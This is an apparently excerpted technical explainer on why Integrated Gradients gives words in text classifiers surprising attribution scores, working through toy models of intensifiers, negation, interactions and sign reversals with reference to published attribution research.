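# Why Integrated Gradients gives words unexpected scores: sign reversals, intensifiers and shifts on unedited tokens

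## What Integrated Gradients computes, and what readers expect from it

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network. It gives each part of the input a signed number, called an attribution score, and these scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on a neutral one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied it to image classifiers, a chemistry model, a question classifier and a translation system. For text, the usual display is a sentence with positive scores in one color and negative scores in another, and the scores often surprise people. The word "very" may get a score near zero in "very good". A word that helps a prediction may get a negative score, and a word's score may change when someone edits a different word.

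A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input number changes slightly. A logit is the raw number that a classifier computes for a class before converting it into a probability. IG can explain a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits. The one the user picks is called the target output, written *F* below.

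### From gradients to token scores

The calculation starts from a baseline, an input that stands for "no information". Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by how people assign blame, which involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For images they use a black picture, and for text they recommend replacing every embedding with zeros. They concede that no real sentence corresponds to this input, but training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Padding tokens and mask tokens are common alternatives, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal in transformers.

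A path then leads from the baseline to the real input. IG takes the straight line, on which all the embeddings grow together: halfway along, with a zero baseline, every word in the sentence is at half strength. For a single embedding number $x_i$ with baseline value $x'_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

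where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that this number travels. A token has many such numbers, so its score is the sum over the dimensions $d$ of its embedding:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_d \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x)$$

In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. Potts's Stanford teaching slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, break the calculation into five steps: choose *m* evenly spaced fractions, build the intermediate input at each one, compute the gradient there, average the gradients, and multiply by the distance. His example runs a RoBERTa sentiment model on "This is illuminating!", which becomes six tokens of 768 numbers each, and reduces those 4,608 values to one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral,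 though they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation network.

The scores satisfy a property that the literature calls completeness:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{score}(t) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. Adding up gradient times movement from one end to the other gives the total change in *F*. Users can therefore check whether the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and take more steps if they don't.

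### Why the method uses a path

The gradient at an input can be zero even when the input affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function *F*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. The flat part is an example of saturation, where further evidence hardly changes the output. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0. IG instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. It multiplies this average, ½, by the distance, 2, and gives *x* a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

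The same three researchers had shown the problem on text a year earlier, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016). They took a recurrent language model for the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, and looked at its prediction after "the shareholders claimed more". The model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The plain gradient for "more" was slightly negative, at −0.0009. They wrote that this "betrays our intuition", since "than" so often follows "more". IG gave "more" a score of 0.6609. IG was thus introduced partly to fix counterintuitive signs.

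The preprint does not comment on some odd scores in the same example. IG gave "claimed" 0.1890, but it gave "the" −0.1814 and "shareholders" −0.1363. The four scores total 0.5322, slightly more than the output. A baseline probability cannot be negative, so the excess must be approximation error from using a finite number of steps. That error is tiny compared with the −0.1363 for "shareholders". The scores alone are not enough to establish whether "shareholders" made "than" less likely.

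### Two simpler quantities

An obvious way to measure a word's effect is to remove it. The leave-one-out effect of a token is the output with the token present minus the output with it removed or replaced. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution for language models, calls this token ablation. It advises students to treat the result as ground truth when validating other scores, but warns that gaps in a sentence make unnatural inputs.

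Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the leave-one-out effect in a form that can be compared exactly with IG. With a zero baseline, both equal an input value times an average gradient, but they average the gradient over different paths. For leave-one-out, one feature grows from zero to its real value while all the others stay at full strength, so the result measures what a word adds to an otherwise complete sentence. An IG score measures how much of the total change in output comes through that word's numbers as the whole sentence grows from zero, which is a less familiar quantity.

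The local gradient at the real input measures a third thing, how fast the output would change if the word's numbers shifted very slightly. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, help decide where to put the next dollar. The investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final $115,000, so the first has the smaller gradient but the larger contribution. IG with a zero baseline gives these contributions.

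They also proved how far such quantities can agree. Their test removes any group of *n* features together and compares the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. The two always match for leave-one-out when *n* = 1, and for IG when *n* covers every feature, which is completeness again. For none of the methods they studied do the two match at every *n* unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature is too few to describe how features combine.

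### Three expectations, and a model that meets them

People tend to read three things into a colored sentence. They take the sign of a score as the direction of the word's effect, and Ancona and colleagues describe the usual heat map as red for features that raise the target output and blue for features that suppress it. Readers also take the size of a score as the strength of the effect, and Bau Lab lists deciding which inputs to modify among the uses of attribution. Finally, they expect a word that nobody edited to keep its score. This expectation assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify this assumption behind heat-map explanations in general, without endorsing it.

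All of this is true for some models. Suppose each token's embedding is a pair of numbers (a, b), and a sentiment logit is 0.2 plus the sum of 2a − b over all tokens. The gradient for each token is (2, −1) everywhere, so a single step computes IG exactly. With a zero baseline, IG gives the following results for the input "good but slow".

| Token | Embedding | IG score | Logit without the token | Leave-one-out effect |
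|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, −0.5) | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | −1.3 | 1.2 − (−1.3) = 2.5 |
| but | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| slow | (−0.4, 0.7) | −0.8 − 0.7 = −1.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 − 2.7 = −1.5 |

The logit is 1.2, the baseline logit is 0.2, and the scores add up to the difference, 1.0. Each score's sign and size match the effect of removing that word. Replacing "slow" with "short", whose embedding is (0.1, 0.3), gives the new word a score of −0.1 and leaves the score for "good" at 2.5.

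Real models can come close to this. Ancona and colleagues found that a very shallow network processed each word in IMDB movie reviews almost independently of its context, and all the methods they compared produced nearly the same scores.

Even in the additive case, a display can give a word a misleading sign. The code in Potts's RoBERTa example subtracts the mean score from every token's score and divides by the overall magnitude before coloring the words. The word "but", whose raw score is exactly 0, would then appear at about −0.11, in the negative color. When a sign is puzzling, it helps to check the raw scores first.

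### What the definition guarantees

One interaction, a part of the output that depends on two words together, is enough to break all three expectations. Let *b* be 1 when "bad" is present and 0 when it is absent, define *n* the same way for "not", and let the sentiment output be *F* = 3*nb* − 2*b*. Then "bad" alone gives −2, "not" alone gives 0, and "not bad" gives +1, which are sensible outputs. On the straight path, *b* and *n* both equal α, so the gradient for "bad" is 3α − 2, which averages −0.5, and the gradient for "not" is 3α, which averages 1.5. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

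These scores differ from the effects of removing each word. Removing "bad" from "not bad" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out effect is +1, yet its score is −0.5. Removing "not" lowers the output by 3, twice the word's score. Replacing "not" with a word that this model ignores lowers the score of "bad" from −0.5 to −2, although "bad" itself is unedited. The scores contain no numerical error. They behave this way because the gradient for "bad" depends on how much of "not" is present, and the path passes through points where "not" is only partly present. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues had listed the underlying limit, which is that attribution scores cannot represent interactions between features.

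The axioms behind IG do not rule any of this out. Besides completeness, they require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores, that an input the function does not depend on gets zero, that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores, and that interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores. The axioms tie a score to the effect of an edit only when the input differs from the baseline in a single token. Completeness then forces that token's score to equal its leave-one-out effect, but ordinary sentences differ from the baseline in nearly every token.

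The sign expectation has a respectable precedent in economics. IG is mathematically the same as the Aumann–Shapley rule, which divides the cost of a joint project among its participants. An extra demand never lowers the total cost in that setting, so nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the condition for this: the function must never decrease in any input, and the path must only move upward. Deep networks do not satisfy this condition, and a single coordinate of a word embedding has no natural "more" or "less". The same paper also shows that the 2017 paper's claim that only path methods satisfy its axioms is false as stated, because it relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes never-decreasing functions, and repairs the claim by adding an axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic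 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of axioms that each single out IG within a class of methods. These results are a reason to choose IG if one wants those axioms, but they have no bearing on whether a score of −0.5 predicts what happens when a user deletes a word.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general negative result. It covers any method that, like IG, is complete and treats features separately when the model does. For moderately rich model classes, a user who has only the scores cannot in general do better than random guessing about how the output responds to a change in a feature near the input. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the output is insensitive to it. This is because IG depends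 on the model's behavior along the whole path from the baseline, so two models can behave differently near the input and still receive identical scores. The theorem is a worst-case result about small changes to a numerical feature, whereas deleting a word is a large jump, and the paper's experiments used tables and images, not text. It therefore rules out a general guarantee without establishing how often IG scores mislead users of a trained language model.

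Scores also depend on the baseline, even when the sentence stays the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example of a product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each input scores ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from its baseline value. Each pair of scores is correct for its baseline.

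### Faithfulness and plausibility

A score can be wrong by either of two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg separate and researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They argue that human judgment can only measure plausibility, since someone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

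In the "not bad" calculation, removing "bad" lowers the output, so a positive score on "bad" would have matched the leave-one-out effect. Most readers would have taken that score for a mistake, but they would accept a negative score without a second look because "bad" is a negative word. Whether a score surprises readers is therefore a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

An odd score can mean that IG misdescribes the model, that the model behaves oddly, or that the reader expected something IG does not provide. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between problems with the method, problems with the model, and side effects of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead.

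## Intensifiers: how credit is divided when one word strengthens another

An intensifier such as "very" has little polarity of its own and strengthens the word it modifies. Nearly all of its effect on a sentiment model is therefore an interaction, and IG has to divide that effect between two words. The smallest model that behaves this way has two inputs. Let *p* be +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 when there is no adjective, and let *v* be 1 when "very" is present and 0 otherwise. The sentiment output is

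$$F = p(1+v) = p + pv$$

so "good" gives 1, "very good" gives 2, "bad" gives −1, "very bad" gives −2, and "very" alone gives 0.

### "Very good" and "very bad"

From a zero baseline, both inputs grow together, and at fraction α of the path the model receives α*p* and α*v*. The gradient for "very" is the current strength of the adjective, α*p*, which averages *p*/2 over the path. The gradient for the adjective is 1 + α*v*, which averages 1 + *v*/2. Multiplying each average by the distance its input travels gives

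$$\mathrm{score}(\text{very}) = \frac{pv}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(\text{adjective}) = p\left(1+\frac{v}{2}\right)$$

| Input | Output | Score of "very" | Leave-one-out effect of "very" | Score of the adjective | Leave-one-out effect of the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| very bad | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

The score for "very" correctly changes sign with the word it modifies. "Very" raises the output in "very good" and lowers it in "very bad", and its leave-one-out effect changes sign in the same way. The score measures the direction in which "very" moves the target output, not how much it strengthens the sentiment, so it need not be positive in both phrases. The choice of target output can hide the sign change. People often explain whichever class the model predicted, which for "very bad" is the negative class. If the logit for that class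 is −*F*, "very" scores +0.5 in both phrases. Two heat maps of "very bad" from the same model can therefore show "very" in opposite colors if they explain different classes.

Adding "very" to "good" raises the output from 1 to 2, but IG gives "very" only half of the extra point. The other half goes to "good", raising its score from 1 to 1.5 even though that word wasn't edited. Most readers would rather give one point to each word. But "very" does nothing without an adjective, so the extra point depends on both words and IG splits it between them. Leave-one-out gives the full extra point to both words, so its two effects add up to 3 for an output of 2.

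Intensifiers differ in strength, which we can represent with a factor *k* in *F* = *p*(1 + *kv*). The intensifier scores *kp*/2, which is *k*/(2 + 2*k*) of the total. A word that doubles the sentiment gets a quarter of the credit, and one that adds 20% gets about 8%. The share stays below one half however large *k* is, so in this model the intensifier never scores higher than the adjective.

*k* may usually be small. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) compares sentiment scores for words with and without a modifier. Negators changed the scores most, by an average of 0.926 points for positive words and 0.791 for negative ones. Degree adverbs, which include "very", had only a minor effect. They sometimes weakened a word, and the same adverb could affect words of the same polarity differently. A model that had learned to match these judgments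 would respond weakly to "very", and a score near zero would accurately reflect that response.

### Logits and probabilities

The target output also affects how much credit "very" gets. Suppose the classifier multiplies the toy output by 3 to get a logit, then converts the logit into a probability. "Good" then has a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.953, while "very good" has a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.998. When the target is the logit, "very" scores 1.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 3, so its score is half its effect, as before. When the target is the probability, removing "very" lowers it by only 0.045, but numerical integration gives the word a score of 0.086, nearly twice that drop.

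The difference comes from saturation. Most of the rise in probability happens early on the path, while both words are at low strength, and "very" receives part of the credit for it. By the end of the path, the probability has almost stopped responding to either word. Integrated Gradients can therefore give the same intensifier in the same model less or more credit than leave-one-out does, depending on whether the user explains the logit or the probability.

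### Products of powers

The even split of *pv* is one case of a general rule. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) decomposes an output into what each input does alone and the synergy of each group of inputs, which is what the group adds beyond its smaller parts. For two words, the synergy is the output with both, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output at the baseline. For "very good" that is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

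Complete attribution methods differ in how they share out synergies. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time, averages each input's contribution over all possible orders, and ends up dividing every synergy equally. IG takes account of the synergy's mathematical form. For a product of powers with a zero baseline, the score of input *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{m_i}{m_1+\dots+m_n}\; x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots x_n^{m_n}$$

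so each input receives credit in proportion to its exponent. To see why, write *M* for the sum of the exponents. At fraction α of the path, the gradient for $x_i$ is $m_i\,\alpha^{M-1}$ times the full product divided by $x_i$. The average of $\alpha^{M-1}$ between 0 and 1 is 1/*M*, and multiplying by the distance $x_i$ cancels the division.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with $x_1^{100}x_2$, where both inputs equal 2. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output. IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, which they consider much more equitable. They also prove that, for functions with a convergent Taylor series, IG is the only linear method that divides such products in proportion to their exponents and satisfies a continuity condition. Under this condition, as polynomial approximations get closer to a function, their scores must approach the function's scores.

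The exponent on a numerical input helps describe how strongly the output responds to that input. For a word, it describes how the model treats a partly present word, which never occurs in a sentence. A second model, $F = p + p^3v$, gives the same output as the first for every phrase above, because $p^3$ equals *p* when *p* is −1, 0 or 1. But the exponents in its interaction are 3 and 1, so in "very good", "very" scores 0.25 and "good" scores 1.75. A third model, $F = p + pv^3$, also gives the same outputs, but "very" scores 0.75 and "good" 1.25. Higher exponents can bring the score of "very" arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives "very" 0.5 in all three models because it is calculated only from inputs where each word is fully present or absent.

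Each of these IG scores is correct for its model, because the models do differ on inputs between the baseline and the phrase. But a user who wants to know how much "very" matters in actual phrases would want the same answer for all three.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a network on an artificial language in which each word had a value from −2 to 2 and an intensifier doubled the value of the next word. The trained network added 1 to its running total for "good" and 2 for "extremely good", so it combined whole words correctly. This result doesn't show how IG would divide the 2 between "extremely" and "good", because that depends on the network's outputs for partial words.

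With more intensifiers, IG gives each one a smaller share of its leave-one-out effect. If "really" multiplies the sentiment in the same way as "very", "really very good" gives an output of 4. Expanding the product leaves one term for "good" alone, two terms that pair "good" with one intensifier, and one term that needs all three words. IG gives "good" 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓, or 2.33, and each intensifier ½ + ⅓, or 0.83. Removing either intensifier would halve the output, a loss of 2, so each intensifier's score is 42% of its leave-one-out effect, down from 50% with one intensifier. A phrase such as "not very good" also has three interacting words, and its scores can have the wrong sign as well.

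### When a stronger word gets a lower score

So far, a stronger intensifier has at least had a higher score. This can fail in a model with diminishing returns, even if the output never falls when an input rises. Take

$$F(x,y) = \frac{xy}{x+y}$$

with *F* = 0 at the baseline (0, 0). One can think of *x* as the strength of the intensifier and *y* as the strength of the adjective, with the weaker of the two limiting the output. IG gives

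$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \frac{xy^2}{(x+y)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_y = \frac{x^2y}{(x+y)^2}$$

| Input | Output | Score of *x* | Score of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *x* = 3, *y* = 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

Tripling *x* raises the output by half, but it lowers the score of *x* and more than doubles the score of *y*, which has not changed. This happens because changing *x* moves the whole path. The gradient for *x* is $y^2/(x+y)^2$, which depends only on the ratio of the inputs, so it is constant along a straight line from zero. It is 1/4 when the inputs are equal and 1/16 when *x* is three times *y*, even at points on the path where *x* is still small. The distance has tripled, but the average gradient has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, so the score of *x* falls. With *y* fixed, the score of *x* rises until *x* equals *y* and then declines towards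 zero.

Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, uses this function as a counterexample for IG and traces it to the theory of cost sharing, where the violated property is called demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, apply the property to models, where it means that if a function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value with everything else fixed should never lower the feature's score. In cost sharing, a rule that violates this property lets a participant reduce their own bill by ordering more.

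IG's failure of demand monotonicity follows from other properties that make it attractive. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) study cost-sharing rules that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing for demands that do not affect the cost. They consider four further axioms and show that the only combinations compatible with these requirements are three pairs. The Aumann–Shapley rule, IG's counterpart in economics, is the one that satisfies scale invariance and average cost pricing. Scale invariance means units of measurement do not matter. Average cost pricing means that when the cost depends only on the total amount ordered, everyone pays the same price per unit. None of the three pairs includes both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity, so a rule of this kind cannot have both.

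Sundararajan and Najmi prove the corresponding results for attribution. Their Baseline Shapley method computes Shapley values with absent features set to their baseline values. Among methods that satisfy a shared list of axioms, only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, and only IG satisfies proportionality, their version of average cost pricing. Since the two methods give different scores, IG cannot satisfy demand monotonicity in general. For *xy*/(*x* + *y*), Baseline Shapley always gives each input half of the output, so the score of *x* rises from 0.25 to 0.375 in the example above. For the cube of $x_1 + x_2$, with inputs 5 and 1, IG splits the output of 216 in proportion to the inputs, into 180 and 36. Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46, and Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG result "a bit more principled".

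Another of their examples shows how badly IG can break the monotonicity axiom. The output is the smaller of two inputs, and at (5, 1) IG gives all the credit to the second, because it is the smaller one along the entire path. They consider this reasonable if one regards the second input as the critical one. But at (0.5, 1) the first input is the smaller and scores 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 doubles the output and takes its score from 0.5 to 0. (The preprint gives Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 at (5, 1). By its own definition they should be 0.5 each, since the output is 0 whenever either input is at its baseline.)

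How much this matters depends on the question. The guarantee against negative scores still holds for functions that never decrease, and Chen argues that demand monotonicity may be unnecessary in some cases. He adds that someone who wants to explain an increase can use the earlier input as the baseline. For the toy intensifier, the path would then start at "good" instead of at zero. Only "very" would change along it, so completeness would give "very" the full point. For text, demand monotonicity is only a rough guide anyway, because embedding numbers have no natural "more" or "less".

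### Reporting the interaction separately

Since the difficulty comes from dividing an interaction between words, one remedy is to give the interaction its own score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, do this for pairs with a method they call Integrated Hessians. An IG score is itself a function of the input, so they apply IG a second time, to the score of feature *i*, and ask how much of it comes from feature *j*. For two different features, with path fractions α and β, the result is

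$$\Gamma_{i,j}(x) = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative inside the integral measures how the gradient for one feature changes as the other grows, which is zero in an additive model. A feature's main effect, $\Gamma_{i,i}$, is its IG score minus its interactions with all other features. The main effects and interactions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

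In "very good", the second derivative is 1 everywhere and αβ averages ¼, so each order of the pair gives 0.25 and the interaction totals 0.5. Subtracting 0.25 from each IG score leaves a main effect of 1.25 for "good" and 0.25 for "very", which is odd because "very" has no effect alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Integrated Hessians in general assigns part of a pure interaction to the main effects. They propose an augmented version that assigns the effects of single features and pairs directly from the synergies, and uses Integrated Hessians only for interactions among three or more features.

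| Method | "very" | "good" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.5 | 1.5 | no separate score |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The augmented scores match the model's description, in which "good" contributes 1, "very" contributes nothing alone, and the two together add another 1. The scores are the same for all three models, despite their different exponents.

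The sign of an interaction shows whether combining the words pushes the target output up or down, not whether one word strengthens the other. The pair "very bad" scores −0.5 with Integrated Hessians, although "very" reinforces "bad" just as it reinforces "good". An interaction can also be positive because the combination weakens a negative effect. Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, further on movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and found that several negative adjectives describing the same movie interacted positively with each other. If two such adjectives each gave −2 alone but only −3 together, their interaction would be +1, because −3 is 1 higher than the sum of their separate effects, −4.

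Their other sentiment examples show interactions between words, which a list of word scores leaves out. They compared DistilBERT, which reached 91% accuracy on validation data, with a convolutional network that reached 82%. On "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted positive with 98.2% confidence and the convolutional network predicted negative with 97.6%. "Not" and "bad" interacted positively in DistilBERT, while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain why only DistilBERT got the sentence right.

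Integrated Hessians requires considerably more computation than IG. It needs second derivatives, and the number of token pairs rises from 15 in a 6-token sentence to 124,750 in a 500-token text. Janizek and colleagues report that fewer than 300 sample points usually suffice, and often about 50, with larger models tending to need more. In their timing tests on a five-layer network, Integrated Hessians was slower than other methods with few features but scaled better. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of a Shapley-based interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Replacing each unit with a smooth approximation at explanation time solves this problem, but the network being explained is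 then slightly different from the original.

Even then, the interaction scores cover only pairs of words. Suppose one point of the model's output for "really very good" requires all three words. Integrated Hessians spreads that point over three main effects of 1/9 each and three pairs of 2/9 each, and the augmented version does the same. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, criticizes the restriction to pairs because predictions about language often depend on longer structures. His thesis uses a BERT model for hate speech to test a method that scores whole groups of words. The method's scores for single words were less faithful than IG's on his metrics but agreed better with human annotations, and its scores for groups did well on faithfulness. However, every score must be non-negative, so the method can show that "very bad" is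 important but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

It is also unclear how accurate pairwise scores are for real text. Janizek and colleagues tested their method quantitatively on simulated data with known interactions, where it generally did better than the alternatives, but for sentiment they give individual sentences as examples.

### Published scores for intensifiers

In one of those sentences, which contains the phrase "painfully funny", IG gave the intensifier "painfully" a negative score, while Integrated Hessians found a large positive interaction between the two words. Unlike "very", "painfully" has a negative meaning of its own. If it contributed −0.7 alone and "funny" contributed 1, a synergy of +1 would bring the phrase to 1.3. IG would then give "painfully" −0.7 plus half of the synergy, or −0.2, although removing the word would lower the output by 0.3. These numbers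 are invented, and the published example does not establish what removing "painfully" would have done in DistilBERT. They do show that IG can give such a word a negative score even when the model handles the phrase correctly.

A more recent study, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026), applied IG and two other methods to a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and reports that IG consistently highlighted adjectives, negations and intensifiers. This matches what people expect of intensifiers, but the evidence is a qualitative reading of bar charts. The paper's IG chart is for a positive review, and the words it singles out, "wonderful" and "engaging", are not intensifiers. The study gives no average score for intensifiers and does not compare their scores with the effect of removing them. It judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence"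 the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg would count as plausibility.

There appears to be no published measurement of IG scores for intensifiers over a large set of sentences, only single heat maps and general impressions like these. Making one would not be hard. It would take many pairs of sentences, with and without the intensifier, and for each pair the intensifier's IG score divided by the change in the logit when the intensifier is removed. For an intensifier with no polarity of its own, a ratio near one half would suggest that the model combines the two words roughly as a product. A ratio far from one half would suggest that the model behaves differently at partial word strengths, or that the words interact with the rest of the sentence.

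## Sign reversals: when the score and the word's effect disagree

"Sign reversal" can mean that a word's score has the opposite sign to its leave-one-out effect in the same sentence, or that the word scores positive in one input and negative in another. A change between inputs may be accurate, as it was for "very" in "very good" and "very bad". A mismatch with the leave-one-out effect is harder to defend, and it can occur in a model that behaves sensibly.

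### "Not very good"

Take the earlier model for "very good" and let "not" multiply the sentiment by −0.2:

$$F = p(1+v)(1-1.2n)$$

Here *n* is 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise. "Good" still gives 1 and "very good" gives 2, while "not good" gives −0.2 and "not very good" gives −0.4. The issue is whether the scores describe this model, although English speakers may disagree with the last two values because "not very good" can be milder than "not good".

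Multiplying out the brackets for "not very good" gives *p* + *pv* − 1.2*pn* − 1.2*pvn*. From a zero baseline, IG divides each term equally among the words in it.

| Word | IG score | Output without the word | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| very | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| not | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 | 2 | −2.4 |

The scores add up to −0.4, as they should, but two of the three have the wrong sign if read as effects. Removing "very" raises the output from −0.4 to −0.2, so the word was lowering the output, yet IG gives "very" a positive score. The same happens with "good".

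This happens because "not" is only partly present early on the path. At fraction α, the gradient for "very" is α(1 − 1.2α), where α is the strength of "good" at that point and 1 − 1.2α is the effect of "not".

| Fraction of the path | Output | Gradient for "very" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.075 |
| 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.200 |

In this model, "not" reverses the phrase's sentiment only after reaching five-sixths of its full strength. Until then the phrase counts as weakened praise, and "very" strengthens the praise. That part of the path adds 0.116 to the score of "very", and the last sixth subtracts only 0.016. The leave-one-out effect depends only on the complete phrase, where "very" strengthens a negative judgment.

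Whether the signs disagree depends on the strength of the negation. If "not" multiplies the sentiment by 1 − *c*, then "very" scores 1/2 − *c*/3 and has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − *c*. The signs disagree for "very" when *c* is between 1 and 1.5, and for "good" when *c* is between 1 and 1.8. A "not" that fully reverses the sentiment has *c* = 2, which gives both words a score of −0.17, with the correct sign. In this model, the signs therefore disagree only when the negation makes the phrase slightly negative.

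Integrated Gradients can give a word different scores in two models that agree on every phrase, as with "very good", and here the difference can reverse the score's sign. Adding 0.6(*n*²*v* − *nv*²) to the formula does not change the output when *n* and *v* are 0 or 1, but it lowers the score of "very" from 0.1 to −0.1 and raises that of "not" from −1.0 to −0.8.

A variant called sequential IG avoids the problem by building a separate baseline for each word, in which every other word stays in place. Only one token changes along each path, so its score equals its leave-one-out effect, and "very" gets −0.2. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. Here they total −3.0. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reports timing tests in which sequential IG took about ten times as long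 as ordinary IG. A user who only wants the total score for each word can get the same number by running the model with and without the word.

### Negation in trained models

Trained models produce similar scores. Aghababaei and colleagues applied IG to BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers* (Aghababaei, 2025), a thesis on the same work, gives the example "This person is far from being lazy!" The model rates the sentence positive, but "person" and "lazy" get negative scores. In "These people are not lazy at all!", "not" gets most of the attribution.

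A negative score for "lazy" fits the pattern of "bad" in "not bad". Neither source reports what the model does without "lazy", so we can't tell whether the score contradicts the word's effect. The researchers treated the negative score as a display problem. Their software changes any score whose sign conflicts with the overall rating to zero, and combines a negation's score with the scores of the words it governs. Three psychologists judged the processed displays for 178 texts, rating them highly for finding agentic words and reporting false alarms in about 20% of the texts. The software had already hidden the conflicting signs, so these ratings don't measure how often the raw signs looked wrong.

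A negation can also be part of a word, as in "uninteresting". *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) applied IG to Flan-T5-xxl, an 11-billion-parameter language model, using the probability of its answer as the target output. Prefixes that turned a root word negative got high scores when the model judged the sentiment of single words. But Truong and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the scores when the model judged whether a word contained a negation, although it answered about 92% of those questions correctly. The evidence consists of selected heat maps, but it suggests that a model can handle negation well even if IG doesn't give the negating token a consistent score.

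### How the target output sets the sign

A score can also have an unexpected sign because it measures a different quantity from the one the reader has in mind. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the rest of a sentence gives the target class a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 0. One more word adds 1 to the target logit and 2 to the other, which moves them to 3 and 2. The target logit has risen, but the probability of the target class has fallen from 0.88 to 0.73 because the other logit rose more.

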